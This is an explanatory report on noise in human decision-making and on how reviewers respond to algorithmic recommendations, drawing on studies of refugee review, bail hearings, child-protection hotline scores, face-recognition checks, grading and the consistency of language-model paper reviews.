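When Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board rejects a refugee claim, the claimant can ask the Federal Court to review the decision. A judge first reads the papers and decides whether there is an arguable case. Judges approve 14% of requests at this stage and give no reasons. Approved cases go to a full hearing, usually before a different judge, who hears the lawyers' arguments but very rarely sees new evidence. Judges approve 44% of cases at the hearing. The court assigns judges at both stages according to its schedule, not the content of the case. Judges told Norris that they rarely look up who made the first decision.

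Suppose two first-stage judges each receive 1,000 requests from the same mix and approve 150. At the hearings, 72 of the first judge's approved cases succeed (48%), compared with 57 of the second judge's (38%). Since the two were equally strict, the first was better at picking cases that other judges also find strong, unless luck explains the difference. Among real judges who approved about 15% of requests, Norris found that success rates at the hearing ranged from 38% to 48%, after adjusting for the hearing judge's leniency and for small numbers of cases.

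The method requires only that second-stage judges be more likely to approve cases that judges in general consider strong, so it does not assume that the second judge is right. It therefore measures how well a judge's choices match those of colleagues. In Fischman's imaginary court, where two judges are always wrong and one is always right, the method would give the worst score to the judge who is always right.

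To compare judges with different approval rates, Norris used a model in which every case has a strength r, and a judge approves the case when

r > t + e

Here t is the judge's threshold, which is higher for stricter judges, and e is an error that varies from case to case and is small for a consistent judge. For the median first-stage judge, the errors varied slightly more than the strength of the cases, with standard deviations of 1.08 and 1 respectively.

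From this model, Norris estimated how often two first-stage judges with nearly identical approval rates would disagree:

| Measure | If their errors are unrelated | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases on which they disagree | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Share of one judge's approvals that the other would reject | 57.6% | 15.2% |

The two estimates in the middle column imply that these judges each approved about 11.5% of requests. Judges who approved that share at random would disagree on about 20% of cases. By this rough calculation, the real judges agreed more often than they would have by chance, but their level of agreement was closer to chance than to perfect.

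When Norris included judges with different approval rates, the average disagreement rose to 23.1%. More than half of that disagreement would therefore remain if every judge were equally strict. These real cases show the same pattern as the sentencing experiment.

Norris thinks most of the inconsistency comes from misjudging individual cases, not from lasting differences in how judges read the law. If some judges cared most about fair procedure and others about the danger a refugee faced, pairs of judges with the same priority should agree unusually often. The data showed no clear sign of such pairs. But the test can only detect preferences that judges share. If each judge had different quirks, no pair would stand out, even if the quirks were permanent. No judge received the same papers twice, so the evidence that the inconsistency is occasion noise and not stable pattern noise is indirect.

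Other results make it more likely that the model measures something real. Judges with higher consistency scores tended to get better ratings from refugee lawyers. Consistency improved sharply during a judge's first year and more slowly for at least another nine. Heavy workloads reduced it, but only among judges in their first five years. It was higher among judges appointed after 1988, when a reform gave expert committees a veto over the government's candidates.

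As a result, many claimants who would have won at a hearing never get one. Norris estimates that if every request had gone to a full hearing, 19.4% would have succeeded instead of 6%. Between 1995 and 2012, that would have meant about 11,400 successful cases instead of 3,700.

These figures depend on assumptions about how errors are distributed and on treating the strength of a case as a single scale. Another version of *Judicial Errors* calculates bounds without assuming a particular distribution. It finds disagreement in at least 17% of all appeals, two and a half times the minimum from existing methods. It also rejects the assumption that lenient judges approve every appeal that stricter judges would. Fischman's minimum would be exact if that assumption held.

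A second stage of review is a poor check on the first if the cases that reach it are unrepresentative. *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, research shows* (Parker, 2015) describes David Hausman's research on American immigration judges. Some judges ordered deportation up to three times as often as their colleagues, but appeals did not overturn the harsh judges' decisions any more often. Hausman found that harsh judges also decide quickly, which leaves people less time to find a lawyer and eventually appeal. The appeals that are filed are therefore a small and skewed sample of these judges' decisions.

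The Canadian method avoids this problem because every approved request goes forward, whether or not the claimant has the energy to pursue it. In the benefits office, only people whose payments have stopped have a reason to appeal. Nobody appeals against an override, so a low rate of successful appeals would not indicate whether the overrides were sound.

### Similar bail cases in Houston

Some researchers instead look for pairs of similar real cases. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with bail hearings in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. Most people arrested there for minor offences go free without a hearing. The rest, including those accused of domestic violence or of offending while awaiting trial, go before a magistrate, who may release them on a personal bond (a promise to return to court) or require money first.

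The dataset covers 22,361 cases from 2020 to early 2025, and the analysis compares 21 magistrates. They refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases. Manchanda and colleagues excluded cases that a magistrate approved on paper without a hearing, so agreement would probably be higher across all arrests.

For each magistrate, a program searched for short sequences of yes/no questions, such as whether the defendant was under 25, that predicted the magistrate's decisions. It kept every sequence that worked nearly as well as the best one. Manchanda and colleagues called a decision "unexplainable" if none of these sequences predicted it correctly. About 18% of decisions were unexplainable, ranging from 2% to 33% for individual magistrates.

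They then read the paperwork for 100 of these decisions and found an explanation for every one. Some were recording errors, such as ticked boxes for two incompatible kinds of bond. Others depended on events in another county, which the dataset did not cover. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. The rest depended on case details that the dataset lacked. For example, the magistrate granted a personal bond to a man who had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle but not to a man who had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and the dataset recorded both cases as the same class of family assault.

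Manchanda and colleagues attribute these 100 decisions to noise, by which they mean faults and gaps in the data. In noise-audit terms, many of the decisions show a magistrate using private information. Someone with only the dataset would have seen two matching assaults with opposite results and might have blamed the magistrate.

After removing all the unexplainable cases, the researchers drew about 1,000 sets of three cases for each pair of magistrates. Each set contained one case, a similar case decided by the same magistrate, and a similar case decided by the other magistrate. Similar cases had the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

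Each magistrate probably follows fairly stable rules that differ from those of the others. Other results fit this. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a short sequence of questions reproduced at least 85% of the remaining decisions, but a sequence that worked for one magistrate usually worked badly for another. The decisions predicted for two of the magistrates conflicted in 94% of cases where the defendant was 24 or younger.

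However, the gap between 76% and 55% is probably too large. The unexplainable cases were those where magistrates departed from their own usual pattern, so removing them makes each magistrate look more consistent but does much less to make magistrates resemble one another.

Manchanda and colleagues also call 55% close to random guessing, which would be true if magistrates released half the defendants. Two magistrates who each released a random 17.5% of defendants would agree 71% of the time, because they would both refuse most people. An agreement rate well below that suggests the sets of three were not typical of the whole caseload. For example, every pair of magistrates supplied about the same number of sets, so magistrates with few cases counted as much as those with many. The 55% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that two Houston magistrates would agree about an ordinary defendant.

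The magistrates' caseloads also differed. A program given the facts of a case correctly guessed which magistrate had handled it 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% for a random guess. Some magistrates had a larger share of defendants who were poor, or whom the immigration authorities wanted held. Most of the strongest rules for predicting disagreement used facts that varied between magistrates in this way, so some of the apparent differences between magistrates may be differences between their defendants.

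### When variation is evidence of noise

The paperwork from Houston makes it harder to infer noise from different results in similar cases. Suppose all magistrates would decide every case in the same way, so there is no noise. They refuse a personal bond to everyone in a group with similar records, except for the 18% who have a good explanation that the records omit. Two random cases from this group would have different results about 30% of the time (2 × 0.18 × 0.82), so a researcher who matched cases on the records would find only about 70% agreement, even though the magistrates were perfectly consistent.

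If the magistrates received a comparable mix of cases, unrecorded facts would lower agreement equally whether one magistrate or two decided the pair. The difference between the two agreement rates is therefore better evidence of lasting differences between magistrates than either rate alone. The 24% of similar pairs on which one magistrate gave different results is much weaker evidence of occasion noise, because each pair in Houston involved two different defendants, whereas a fingerprint examiner who changes an answer on the second reading has seen the same print twice.

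The 100 explanations don't prove that the magistrates were consistent, either. Manchanda and colleagues did not report a similar reading of the decisions their models predicted correctly, and those files may contain just as many missing details and ticking errors. A magistrate who writes down a reason may also have reached the decision on other grounds. Another magistrate who heard about the same car door might have refused the bond. The paperwork shows that a magistrate had information the dataset lacked, but only an experiment that gave other magistrates the same information could show whether they would have used it in the same way.

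The asylum findings are less vulnerable to missing facts because they rely on random assignment rather than matching. Random assignment should spread applicants with a persuasive letter or an unconvincing manner across all the judges in a court. Missing facts could explain the gap between 5% and 88% in Miami only if one judge had drawn nearly all the weak Colombian claims and another nearly all the strong ones.

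Assigning cases by lottery cannot balance the information that officials find for themselves. If Brandt telephones every employer and Cole never does, Brandt may find more reasons to override a flag, even though both receive the same mix of claims. Their override rates would then differ because Brandt investigated more, and training them to interpret payslips the same way would not remove that difference.

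## Experiments in which reviewers see an algorithm's output

Reviewers of flagged claims see the system's answer before they make their own judgment, but in most of the audits described so far, people judged the material without a recommendation. Showing people a recommendation usually makes them agree with each other more, but this may be because they follow the recommendation even when the facts don't support it.

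### Pricing apartments with and without help

Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues tested several kinds of help on 643 Americans recruited online in 2022. Participants practised by guessing the asking prices of ten New York apartments, learning the real price after each guess. They then priced 30 more from a short list of facts, such as floor area, number of rooms and distance to the subway. Finally, they reviewed their estimates in one of five randomly assigned ways.

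Grgić-Hlača and colleagues measured consistency by calculating how much closer each person's estimate got to the average estimate for that apartment during the review. They measured accuracy the same way, using the real price instead of the average.

| How participants reviewed their estimates | Estimates changed | Gain in accuracy | Gain in consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, without help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
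| One at a time, with a statistical model's price estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| In random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| In pairs they had ordered differently from most people | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| In the same kind of pairs, with the conflict pointed out | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

The gains in the first and third rows are small enough to be due to chance, so a second look alone had no measurable effect.

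The last two methods used a program that had learned from 800 other people which of two apartments most people would think more expensive. If a participant had priced apartment A at $600,000 and B at $900,000, but most people would expect A to cost more, the participant might see the two side by side and could change either price. Telling participants what the majority thought had no measurable effect beyond that of showing them the pair.

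The program never used real prices, so an office could build something similar without knowing the right answers. But it improved accuracy only because the majority was usually right. It predicted the majority's ordering of a pair 98.4% of the time and the true ordering 88.5% of the time. If most reviewers misunderstand a type of claim, the same method would make the few who understand it doubt themselves.

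The model's price estimates reduced participants' errors in dollars much more than the other two effective methods did, but all three reduced the share of wrongly ordered pairs of apartments by about five percentage points. Most of the estimates' advantage probably came from showing participants that their guesses tended to be too low, which comparing two apartments can't reveal when both guesses are low.

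### Agreement with the truth or with the machine

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that advice raises consistency "trivially" if people follow it. Suppose two people price an apartment at $600,000 and $1 million, and both then move halfway towards a displayed estimate of $1.4 million. Their new prices are $1 million and $1.2 million, half as far apart as before. Moving halfway towards any other estimate, accurate or not, would also have halved the gap. If the real price is $800,000, their average error has risen from $200,000 to $300,000.

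In the experiment, participants moved 65% of their estimates towards the model's figure and copied it exactly in nearly half of those cases. The advice was good enough for accuracy to improve too. But the model's average error was $143,200 when the researchers tested it, so if everyone had copied it, they would have agreed completely but still been wrong by a large amount.

Bad advice can even reduce agreement. In a pilot study, the same researchers asked people to predict criminal risk and gave them advice that was right only 58% of the time. Agreement rose for some cases and fell for others, with no significant change overall. It usually fell where people had been right at first and the advice misled them.

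An example shows how both results can happen. Suppose the invented benefits office tests its reviewers on claims whose right answers it knows, and the system recommends either stopping or continuing each payment. The system and the reviewers each get 75% of claims right, and their mistakes are independent. Reviewers who see the recommendation copy it on some claims, chosen at random, and decide the rest as they would have without it.

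| | No recommendation | Reviewers copy half the time | Reviewers copy three-quarters of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers agree | 62.5% | 72% | 84% |
| Decisions that are correct | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Correct when the recommendation is right | 75% | 87.5% | 94% |
| Correct when the recommendation is wrong | 75% | 37.5% | 19% |
| Two reviewers agree when the recommendation is wrong | 62.5% | 53% | 70% |

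Agreement rises by more than 20 points while accuracy stays the same. To find out whether reviewers are converging on the truth or copying the algorithm, a researcher has to compare their accuracy on the same cases with and without the recommendation, separately for right and wrong recommendations. Reviewers who are copying the algorithm will be less accurate when its recommendation is wrong.

Good systems make few mistakes, so researchers often have to add some deliberately. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an experiment in which twelve experts in Taiwan scored twelve teaching videos on ten dimensions, first without AI and then again after seeing an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points.

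It is hard to find a standard that the AI has not influenced. In this experiment, a researcher decided on the correct scores after reading the AI's commentary as well as the experts' ratings, so those scores may be biased towards the AI. The researchers therefore used a second standard, the average of the experts' original ratings without the highest and lowest. Every expert saw the AI's scores in the second round, so unlike the apartment experiment, this one can't separate the effect of seeing those scores from the effect of taking a second look.

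Outperforming the algorithm can also show that reviewers are doing more than copying it. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), expert graders' scores became more alike after they saw feedback from a language model. Their accuracy also rose from 0.71 to 0.77 on a version of kappa that penalises large errors more heavily, while the automated system scored 0.73 on the same essays. Graders who always copied the system would also have scored 0.73, so the experts must have added something of their own.

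### Two scores for the same college applicant

Researchers can vary an algorithm's output at random to test whether it influences people, even when nobody can define the right answer. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* with 19,545 real applications to a selective American university in 2022.

One experiment used two models to predict whether a university would admit an applicant. One model was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. Each scored applicants from 1 to 10. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. Admissions officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model it came from.

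Among the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, the officers admitted 4.4% of those whose higher score they saw and 4.0% of those whose lower score they saw. The difference of 0.42 percentage points could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of model had little effect on admissions, and that their data rule out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But one point is a quarter of 4.0%, so the experiment can't rule out that showing officers the higher score raised an applicant's chance of admission by a quarter.

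The average also includes many applicants whose two scores hardly differed, since the scores were only one step apart in 45% of the disagreements. The results for larger gaps are erratic, and the paper's table of them reverses the sign of the effect for applicants whom the first model scored higher, as the admission rates printed beside it show. With the signs corrected, officers admitted 4.0% of applicants with a three-step gap when they saw the higher score and 1.6% when they saw the lower one. With a five-step gap, they admitted a larger share when they saw the lower score, although only 462 applicants had a gap of that size.

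Across all gaps of two to six steps combined, admission rates were about 4.2% with the higher score and 3.1% with the lower. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large, but this is weak evidence because the two-step minimum was chosen after the results were known. Lee and colleagues also found no effect among applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The score probably had little influence on average, but it may have had some.

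The experiment can't show whether the officers paid little attention to the score or used it while ignoring small differences. The university had also given them good reasons to think for themselves. It presented the score as a rough guide to which applications needed attention, and no applicant passed or failed because of it. The officers could also read recommendation letters that the models had not used. A benefits flag that stops a payment unless somebody overrides it puts more pressure on the reviewer.

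### Checking face-recognition matches

Face-recognition software calculates how similar the faces in two photographs are and reports a match if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A police force that wants to avoid arresting the wrong person can raise the threshold to make false matches rarer. A human reviewer is then supposed to catch the few that remain.

Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, tested how well people detect false matches. They collected false matches from four commercial algorithms and showed them to 801 volunteers who had no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer judged twelve pairs of photographs from one algorithm. Nine pairs showed two different people and three showed the same person.

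The false matches came from three levels of security. At the lowest, where the software would match between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 pairs of strangers, the volunteers missed 8.5% of the false matches. At the highest, where it would match between one in 100,000 and one in a million, they missed 21%. A strict threshold lets through only the strangers whom the software scores as most alike, and many of them evidently look alike to people too, so human reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

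The volunteers also rejected a third of the genuine matches, if "not sure" counts as a rejection. If reviewers with these error rates checked matches at the highest security level, and one match in a hundred was false, they would override 79% of the false matches and 33% of the genuine ones. Only about 2% of their overrides would be right. Working reviewers should do better, because Edakoth and colleagues deliberately chose hard pairs. The high proportion of false matches in the experiment may also have encouraged volunteers to answer "different people".

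Miss rates also varied by algorithm. At the highest security level, the published figures imply miss rates of about 17% for two of the algorithms, 24% for another and 29% for the last, although all four were comparably accurate. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that buyers should consider how easily people can catch an algorithm's mistakes. That is sensible, but each of these miss rates comes from only three pairs of faces, and a different three might have produced a different ranking.

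CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes research by David Dobolyi and colleagues, who gave nearly 4,000 people a standard test of face recognition and found wide differences in ability. People with high scores were much more likely to judge facial similarity as the algorithms did. Agreement with an algorithm can therefore be a sign of skill, when both are good at the task, as well as of copying. Agreement also varied among the six systems tested, and sometimes by whether the faces were Black or white.

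Edakoth and colleagues did not tell their volunteers what the algorithm had decided, so their results show how well people can distinguish two faces. A reviewer who knows that the software has reported a match may miss more of its errors.

### The same wrong grade with two labels

Reviewers may also respond to where they think a recommendation came from. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a pupil's exercise with five answers, clearly marked as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, so the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct and the fair grade was 2, so it was too lenient. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that the grade came from a colleague and the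 rest that it came from an AI system.

| Suggested grade | Average distance from the fair grade, "colleague" label | Average distance from the fair grade, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues put the effect at 0.30 points, or 22% of the distance when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. The label made no significant difference when the suggestion was too lenient. Every flag in the invented benefits office is a recommendation to stop a payment, so any wrong flag is too harsh, which is the kind of error the teachers corrected less when they thought it came from AI.

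The label can't account for all of the error, because even teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the grade ended up 1.38 points away from an answer they could have worked out by counting. The wrong suggestion may have pulled their grades towards it whatever its label, but the experiment can't measure that effect because no group graded the exercise without a suggestion.

Goulas and colleagues attribute the effect of the label mainly to teachers thinking that a harsh AI was competent and responsible for its decisions. This explanation is doubtful because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, even when the suggestion was harsh. The teachers also gave these opinions after grading, so the grade they gave may have influenced them.

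The effect was larger among teachers under 51 and those confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. If the pattern is real, two reviewers could disagree about a claim only because they have different attitudes to AI, and an audit would record this as pattern noise. An audit could also create disagreement by describing the source of a recommendation differently to different reviewers.

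### When the machine's answer varies

A language model's recommendation may itself vary. At the University of Auckland, Zongrui Yang and colleagues had several language models review 200 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, ten times each under identical conditions. According to a news report by Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score all ten times to 56.5% of the papers. Two other models did so for just over 30%.

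Voss compares this with a human reviewer who changes a score from one week to the next, but requiring ten scores to match is a much stricter test than requiring two to match. If just one of the ten scores differed on each of the other papers, any two reviews would disagree 9% of the time. If the scores on those papers were evenly split between two values, the figure would be 24%. Two GPT-6-Sol reviews of the same paper therefore probably disagreed between 9% and 24% of the time, a range that includes the 14% of fingerprint examiners' decisions on non-matching pairs that changed on a retest. The changes were also small, with all ten scores staying within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

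Other tests show that consistency varies greatly between models. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), two reviews of the same paper differed by 0.12 to 0.81 points on average, depending on the language model. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), which tests AI agents on open research problems, one model gave 86.5% of submissions the same overall grade in all four runs, and another did so for 57.7%.

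The model that was less consistent overall was more consistent on the individual criteria, with 94.9% agreement against 89.7% on one set. A submission had to meet every criterion to pass, so one changed answer could reverse the result only if the submission met all the others. The more consistent model did not pass any submission on both main requirements, which made some of its later decisions perfectly consistent.

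A majority vote over several runs would reduce this variation but not the errors the runs share, and using different models helps less than one might hope. Mueller (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, found that panels of eight language models scored conference papers only as well as two or three human reviewers would. The models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. During the later stages of review, including discussion, the models' opinions converged but their shared errors remained.

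Variation in the system's output can make reviewers look noisy when they are not. Suppose Brandt and Cole always copy the system, and the system gives a different answer on 10% of repeat runs. If the office runs it separately for each reviewer, they will disagree on 10% of claims, although neither has used any judgment. Auditors should therefore run the system once for each file, save the output and show every reviewer the same copy. That copy should include any written explanation, since a language model may word its reasons differently even when its score stays the same.

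The office can measure the machine's noise without reviewers by running the machine repeatedly on the same files. It should save the outputs of a fixed formula too, because retraining may change them, as the extra year of data did in the admissions experiment.

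## Differences among reviewers of deployed risk scores

Once an office uses a risk score in its daily work, researchers almost never have two reviewers' decisions on the same case. They have to compare different cases with similar scores and adjust for whatever else the records contain. None of the hotline and court studies below compares identical cases. This matters because two cases can look the same in a dataset but differ in ways the official could see, as the bail paperwork from Houston showed.

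### How a child-protection hotline uses a score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a risk score at its child-protection hotline since August 2016. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener looks the family up in the county's databases and decides whether to send an investigator. Screeners must send one when the caller alleges abuse. For less acute concerns, such as suspected neglect, state law lets the county dismiss the report (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024).

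After entering the details of the call, the screener sees a score from 1 (lowest risk) to 20. The score draws on county records about the children and adults involved, including their history with child welfare, public benefits, the criminal courts and mental health services. It uses nothing the caller said. In the tool's first years, one model predicted whether a child would be removed from home within two years and another predicted whether somebody would report the child again. The screener saw the highest score either model gave any child in the family.

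If a child's removal score was 18 or more, the system marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and only a supervisor could decide otherwise. Below 18 the system recommended nothing, so strictly speaking only mandatory calls could be overridden. For the others, researchers look at alignment, meaning how closely the share of calls that screeners investigate follows the score.

### Senior and junior screeners

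*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) covers 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019 in which the screeners had a choice. Of the 76 screeners, 11 were senior, meaning they had handled at least 300 reports before the tool arrived and at least 300 afterwards. Sixteen were junior, meaning they had started after the tool arrived. The other 49 were temporary or had handled too few reports to count as either.

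The senior screeners ordered investigations more often than the other two groups at every value of the score. The families they screened had almost the same average score as the others' (13.3 for seniors and 13.0 for the others), so the difference was not just due to seniors receiving more high-scoring families. Seniors were still far more likely to order an investigation after Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the month, the supervisor, the types of allegation, the number, age and sex of the people involved, and whether the caller had a legal duty to report. Less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely.

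Junior and senior screeners can differ both in how cautious they are overall and in how much they respond to the score. Suppose, as an invented example, that juniors investigate 30% of calls with a score of 5 and 70% of calls with a score of 18, while seniors investigate 45% and 75%. The seniors are more cautious at both scores, which is level noise if the calls are comparable. They also respond less to the score, since their rate rises by 30 percentage points instead of 40, which is a form of pattern noise. By Fischman's limits, a junior and a senior with these rates could disagree on anywhere from 15% to 75% of the calls scored 5.

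The study can't establish that senior and junior screeners handled comparable calls. Supervisors told the researchers that they sometimes gave more complex cases to experienced screeners, and the study adjusts only for recorded facts. If the seniors heard more alarming calls about families with the same score, they should have investigated more of them. The comparison also leaves out differences within each group, so the 11 seniors may have disagreed with one another as much as they did with the juniors.

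Closer alignment does not mean better decisions either. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good measure of which children were in danger, so they could not tell whether the senior workers had already learned to notice something when the tool arrived or were just quicker to send an investigator. They advise agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve experienced workers' knowledge. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial at another American agency in which showing workers a similar score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, although those workers did not follow the score mechanically.

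### When the hotline showed wrong scores

A software fault let researchers see what screeners do when a score is wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the system might treat a parent with a long record as having none. The county eventually noticed and calculated what the scores should have been. Most of the scores screeners had seen were right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were usually too low. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could look up the correct facts in the same databases.

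De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that screeners saw with the corrected ones, using 11,802 reports for which the system had displayed a score and the screener had a choice. Screeners who merely followed the displayed score would have investigated the same share of calls with a given score, whether or not it was correct. They did not. These are the approximate results for calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15:

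| Displayed score | Calls that screeners investigated | Investigated families that the county accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | almost 60% | more than half |
| Correct or too high | about 30% | 15% |

Screeners were about twice as likely to order an investigation when the true score was higher than the score they were shown. The investigators who visited these families offered services far more often, which suggests the extra investigations were worthwhile.

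Screeners and their supervisors also overrode mandatory flags more often when the flags were wrong. They declined to investigate 34% of all calls with a mandatory flag, but 43% of those whose corrected score was too low to justify one.

The wrong flags still seem to have had some influence. In 2022 the same three researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, reanalyzed the data more carefully in a second paper with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared calls that had the same corrected score and similar allegations, and accounted for who had handled them. A wrong mandatory flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4. Investigations that followed a wrong flag also led to services less often than similar ones. Both results suggest that screeners deferred to the flag.

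The two findings are compatible. Screeners resisted wrong flags more than right ones, but may still have investigated more of the wrongly flagged families than they would have without a flag. Neither finding is secure, since the later study had only 41 calls with a wrong flag. With so few calls, a rate of 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, more than the gap between 57% and 66%. The flag's effect also missed the strict threshold for statistical significance the researchers had set.

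The evidence about scores that were too low is much stronger, but the fault did not occur at random. Among calls with the same corrected score, those with a displayed score that was too low had 1.7 times the odds of an investigation. A low displayed score is unlikely to have made screeners more worried. Fogliato and colleagues think the fault affected families who were at higher risk than even their corrected scores suggested, and these families were more likely to receive services or have an old case reopened. The fault therefore shows that screeners did not follow the score blindly, but not how strongly a given error in the score influenced them. An experiment that varies the score at random can measure that influence.

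Some of the information behind these corrections was in the databases, and the system would have used it too if the queries had worked. Some may have come from the caller, and no version of the score would have included that. The corrections therefore don't prove that the screeners had private information, and decisions like these may add nothing when the score is working properly.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors wondered whether screeners had caught the errors because many of them had learned the job without a score. If so, an office might lose this ability as those screeners left. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this and found no evidence that experience made screeners better at compensating for the fault. Senior screeners investigated more often in general, not just when the score was wrong.

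### Kentucky judges and the same recommendation

Unequal use of a score can also create a gap between groups, even when everyone with the same score gets the same recommendation. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found this in Kentucky's bail decisions.

In Kentucky, a court officer telephoned a judge within a day of an arrest with the details of the case and the defendant's risk level, which came from a 24-point checklist. A score below 14 counted as low or moderate risk. From June 2011, a new law recommended that judges release these defendants without requiring money. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk". These overrides hurt the defendant, unlike those in the invented benefits office.

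The checklist stayed the same, so Albright could study the recommendation separately from the score. Albright used a method called difference-in-differences, which takes the change in decisions about low- and moderate-risk defendants and subtracts the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation. This removes any trend that affected both groups.

The recommendation raised the share of defendants released without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, about 30% of each group had been released this way, so judges were still overriding roughly half of the recommendations for white defendants and six in ten for Black defendants. Before June 2011, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar decisions. Afterwards, white defendants consistently received more favorable decisions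 at the scores that carried a recommendation, but not at the higher scores.

If every judge had followed every recommendation, the difference in the two groups' scores would have made Black defendants 3.3 percentage points more likely to be given money bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, not from judges treating their own Black and white defendants differently. When Albright let the law's effect vary from judge to judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. Most Kentucky judges serve a single county. Fewer than 5% of defendants are Black in more than half of the counties, but more than 30% are in a handful. A judge's response to the recommendation was about four points weaker for every additional ten points in the judge's share of Black defendants.

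An invented example shows how this can happen without any judge considering race. Two judges each see 1,000 defendants and at first release 30% without money bail. Under a new recommendation, one judge raises this to 50% and the other to 40%, for Black and white defendants alike. If 5% of the first judge's defendants are Black and 35% of the second's are, the combined release rate becomes 46% for white defendants and 41% for Black defendants. Among judges, the difference in release rates is level noise, but for Black defendants as a group it is a bias, because it lowers their release rate relative to that of white defendants.

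Albright suggests that a recommendation protects an elected judge politically if a released defendant commits a crime, and that judges in more racially mixed places expect less protection from it. The data fit this explanation but don't establish it, because counties with more Black defendants also tend to be more urban. When the analysis controls for whether a county is rural, the link with the share of Black defendants is similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

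The Kentucky comparison also relies on adjustment, because the judges served different counties and did not draw cases from a common pool. It is stronger than comparing judges at a single point in time because it compares each judge's decisions before and after the law, so a judge won't look unresponsive just because their cases have always been harder. But there were only three months of comparable records from before the law, and the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had already considered it in about 81% of cases, and that the recommendation still had an effect after allowing for this.

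The result was different at the Allegheny hotline, where Fogliato and colleagues found that the racial gap in investigations stayed at nine points. Screeners investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of the others before the tool was introduced, and 62% and 53% afterwards. The researchers saw no sign that screeners followed the score more readily for one group. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used difference-in-differences methods and concluded that the tool had reduced racial disparities in these decisions. How the work is organised may partly explain the contrast with Kentucky. Allegheny's screeners all answer the same hotline, so a screener who distrusts the score will ignore it for families of every kind, whereas a Kentucky judge's attitude affects one county.

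### Treating reviewers' agreement as knowledge

In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) look for cases on which reviewers would agree, rather than trying to explain why they differ. They treat this agreement as a sign that reviewers know something the algorithm did not learn.

An algorithm learns from labels, the recorded outcomes it is trained to predict. The hotline's label was whether a child was removed from home. But screeners are looking for any child at risk, and many of these children need help but don't need to leave their families. A model that predicts removals perfectly could still give a low score to a child whose parents need treatment for addiction. A second problem is that the county learns the outcome only if a screener orders an investigation. If screeners always dismiss a certain kind of report,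 the records can't show what would have happened after an investigation.

The county's records contain only one decision for each call, and it would be expensive to have several screeners judge the same calls and add their shared conclusions to the labels. The researchers therefore estimate agreement indirectly, in three steps.

Researchers first train a model to predict the screeners' decisions from the recorded facts, then pick out the cases where the model gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. Suppose the benefits office's reviewers have overridden 97% of flags on claimants whose employers file payroll records late. If these claims were assigned to reviewers at random, the office could use Fischman's limits to conclude, without having any file reviewed twice, that two reviewers picked at random would disagree on at most 6% of them.

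The next step is for offices where cases are not randomly assigned to reviewers. If Cole handled nearly all the late-payroll claims, the 97% would describe only Cole's habits. For each case, the researchers calculate how much the prediction would change if one reviewer's past decisions counted slightly more. They keep the case if no single reviewer changes the prediction noticeably, or if several reviewers influence it and mostly towards the same decision. The researchers needed this step at the hotline because screeners work different shifts, and night and weekend calls differ from the others.

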